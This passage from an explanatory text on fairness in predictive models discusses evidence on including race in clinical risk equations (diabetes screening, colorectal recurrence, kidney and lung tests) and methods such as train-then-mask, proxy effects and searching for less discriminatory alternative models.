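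But the better predictions changed few decisions. The two models gave the same screening advice to 84% of Asian patients, 93% of white patients, 96% of Hispanic patients and 97% of Black patients. The people whose advice changed were close to the threshold, where the costs and benefits of a test nearly cancel out. If a test costs $100 in money and time and finding a case of diabetes is worth $7,000, someone with a 2% risk gains only $40 on average from being screened (2% of $7,000, minus $100). Coots and colleagues estimated that adding race was worth about $8 per Asian patient, $1.60 per white patient and a few cents per Black or Hispanic patient. They conclude that these gains may not justify using race if it would make patients trust their doctors less.

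This conclusion depends on everyone above the cut-off being able to get a test. If the health system could screen only the riskiest half of Americans, the cut-off would rise to about 6%, and people just below it would lose a test well worth having. The benefit of including race would then be about ten times as large for minorities. Coots and colleagues give organ transplants as an example of a scarce resource. Jobs and training places are often scarce too, so people near the cut-off may lose a lot even when the loss in accuracy is small.

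In cancer care, adding race has had more mixed effects. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) studied 4,230 patients in Southern California who had surgery for colorectal cancer. Their models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, which could help doctors decide how closely to monitor each patient. The table compares models with and without race at a risk threshold of 5%. Net benefit is the value of the recurrences a model finds minus a penalty for the needless tests it causes, shown as a percentage of the best possible result.

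| Patients | Recurrences missed, without / with race | False positive rate, without / with race | Net benefit, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7% / 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5% / 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2% / 66.2% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7% / 67.5% |

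Cancer returned more often in the three minority groups than in white patients, so adding race raised their predicted risks. In these groups, the model then missed fewer recurrences but sent more patients for needless tests. Khor and colleagues conclude that leaving out race may lead to worse care for minorities. Their figures support this for Asian patients, but for Black patients the net benefit was slightly higher when the model left out race. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone closely would have scored better than either model, at 67.5%. The groups were also small, so the share of Asian patients' recurrences missed by the model without race, for example, could plausibly be from 2% to 19%.

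Race can also help correct for an input that is less reliable in one group. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of colorectal cancer, whose quality varied by race in the data. Adjusting for race improved the predictions and increased the share of Black people in the high-risk group. Better family history records might achieve the same thing without using race, but a hospital can't easily recover what earlier doctors didn't record.

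The economist Charles Manski defends the use of race more generally in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021). He argues that a doctor's aim is to do the best for each patient, so race is one more fact that may help predict illness, whether or not anyone knows why. He recognizes that some patients take offense at this, and that the country's racial history gives them reason to fear misuse of the data. The kidney equations show that such fears have some basis.

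### Kidney and lung equations without race

Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood to estimate how well the kidneys are filtering. From 1999, the standard American equations raised the estimate for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle on average and so produced more creatinine. The first equation added 21%, and a later one added 16%. Doctors can refer patients for a transplant once the estimate falls below 20. Under the later equation, a Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got an estimate of about 21 (18 × 1.16) and had to get sicker before qualifying.

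In 2021 a national task force recommended an equation for estimating kidney function without race, and the US transplant network required it from July 2022. In January 2023 the network also told hospitals to give Black patients already on the list credit for the waiting time they had lost. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) examined the results at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients whose records the hospital had to review, 109 gained waiting time, an average of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. By July 2024, 27 of them had received a kidney.

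Another 104 patients got no credit because the hospital couldn't find old laboratory results proving they had qualified earlier. Deleting race from the equation was therefore not enough to undo the effects of having used it, and the hospital needed to know who was Black to compensate them. Obayemi and colleagues say the credits undoubtedly saved lives, but they didn't compare survival rates. Donated kidneys are scarce, and moving one patient up the list moves others down. They didn't measure what happened to those patients.

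The new equation may also err in the opposite direction. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which removing race made estimates too low for Black patients. A respondent quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* makes the same objection. An estimate that is too low can speed up a transplant referral, but doctors also use the estimate to set drug doses, so a patient might get too little of a medicine or be refused it.

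In 2024 the transplant network also removed race from its index of donor kidney quality, which had rated kidneys from Black donors as worse. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* compares the years before and after the change. The share of Black donors' kidneys that surgeons used rose from 66.9% to 71.5%, while the share for other donors rose from 70.1% to 72.1%. Yet the share of Black donors' kidneys used fell within each of the four quality bands. The overall share rose because many of these kidneys moved into better bands, where surgeons use nearly all kidneys. The number of Black donors' kidneys transplanted fell slightly, from 2,838 to 2,765, because hospitals recovered fewer.

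A similar adjustment to lung tests treated lower readings as normal for Black patients. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that lung disease in Black patients often went undiagnosed, and that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against using race to interpret the tests. In a 2024 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, James Diao and colleagues estimated that race-neutral equations could change the diagnosis of 12.5 million Americans. Diagnoses of one kind of lung impairment would rise 141% among Black people and fall 69% among white people. A new diagnosis can bring treatment or disability payments, but it can also disqualify someone from a physically demanding job. These are projections, so they don't show whether patients' health has improved.

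### Using group data only in training

Some researchers propose a compromise in which designers use group membership to build a model but not to make decisions. Amsterdam's reweighting and Sharma's feature adjuster both work this way. Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, suggest a simpler method called train-then-mask:

1. Train the model on all the inputs, including the protected attribute.
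2. When scoring people, give everyone the same value for that attribute, such as "female".
3. Add a constant to every score, chosen to make the decisions as accurate as possible.

The first step, training with the attribute, stops other inputs from standing in for it. At the bank, Eastside applicants default 10.4 percentage points more often than others, but only 8 points more often than others from the same group. A model trained without group membership attributes the full 10.4 points to the neighborhood, while a model trained with it attributes 8 points to the neighborhood and the rest to the group. Masking then removes the group's part, leaving only the 8 points that the neighborhood predicts by itself.

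Ghili and colleagues tested the method on three well-known datasets. The table shows the gap in selection rates between groups, with accuracy in parentheses.

| Prediction and protected attribute | All inputs | Attribute left out | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, sex | 17 points (82.5%) | 16 points (82.4%) | 9 points (82.3%) |
| Good credit, age | 26 points (75%) | 23 points (73%) | 19 points (74%) |
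| No reoffending, race | 35 points (76.8%) | 22 points (76.5%) | 20 points (76.6%) |

Leaving out sex barely changed the gap in predicted income in older census data, but it cut a similar gap by about 80% in the newer census data Höltgen and Oliver used. This is probably because the older data still reveal sex by listing people as "husband" or "wife". The benefit of leaving out demographic information therefore depends heavily on what else is in the data.

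Train-then-mask has two limits. It assumes that the other inputs mean the same thing in every group, which was not true of diplomas in segregated North Carolina. It also discards real differences in risk, so a masked recidivism score would still overstate women's risk relative to men's. The second limit also applies in medicine. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) suggests training a model of pregnancy complications with race and then setting the effect of race to zero. This would keep other inputs from standing in for race, but doctors would lose whatever race added to the predictions.

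### The hair-length example

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, object to related methods that train a model to select groups at equal rates without giving it anyone's group membership. If the other inputs fully reveal group membership, the model can reconstruct it and do anything it could have done with the attribute. If they reveal it only partly, the model will favor people who resemble the disadvantaged group.

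In a simulation of 2,000 job applicants, past hiring had depended only on work experience. Men averaged about 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had not affected hiring. An ordinary model hired by experience, and its impact ratio (women's hiring rate divided by men's) was 0.26. Requiring equal hiring rates raised the ratio to 1.05, but the model achieved this by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and hired some long-haired men with much less. Accuracy fell from 96% to 74%.

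Few employers record hair length, so the researchers also used data on about 9,000 applicants to a master's program. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by changing a quarter of the admitted women's labels to rejections. When they corrected for this bias without using gender, 43 applicants lost their places, including five women whose other characteristics the model associated with men.

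Lipton and colleagues prefer to use group membership openly and set a separate cut-off for each group. The best-qualified women then get in before other women, and nobody gains or loses by resembling the other sex. In the master's data, separate cut-offs brought the impact ratio close to 1.0 with less than a 1% loss in accuracy compared with the blind method. But disparate treatment law restricts separate cut-offs by sex.

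The objection applies less to train-then-mask, which isn't designed to equalize selection rates. In the hair example, it would learn that only experience matters and ignore hair, but it would leave the gap between men and women unchanged.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An organization doesn't have to choose one of these methods in advance. It can build many models and compare them, which is how analysts look for a less discriminatory alternative. Take the employer whose model counts commuting distance against applicants. It might build these candidates:

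| Candidate | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80.0% | 0.70 |
| Without commuting distance | 79.9% | 0.89 |
| With a simpler work history | 79.2% | 0.80 |
| Trained with a penalty for unequal selection | 78.5% | 0.97 |

The search then goes as follows:

1. Decide what the model is for and how to measure whether it works.
2. Build candidates by changing the inputs, the label, the type of model or its settings.
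3. Measure each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on people whose records it has not seen.
4. Discard any candidate that another one beats on both measures. Here the model with a simpler work history drops out.
5. Choose among the rest, and test the winner again on new applicants.

The last test matters because the best of several hundred candidates may have done well partly by luck. The choice in step 5 also requires judgment, because the results alone don't determine it. Dropping commuting distance causes almost no loss of accuracy. The model with the penalty closes nearly all of the remaining gap, but it makes 1.4 more mistakes per 100 applicants than the model without distance, and it may reach equality in the same way as in the hair-length example.

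Upstart, the lending marketplace where Sharma works, ran into this problem. In 2020, after a dispute over its use of applicants' education, the company agreed with two advocacy groups to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm found that Black applicants were approved less often than white ones and looked for alternative models with a smaller gap. When the review ended in 2024, Relman Colfax and Upstart still disagreed about how much less accurate an alternative could be and still count as a replacement.

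All of this requires data on group membership, at least for testing. Höltgen and Oliver could tell that leaving out sex reduced the gap only because the census had recorded sex. If a lender has to estimate its applicants' race, the errors in its estimates may be larger than the difference between two candidate models, and it could pick the wrong one without noticing.
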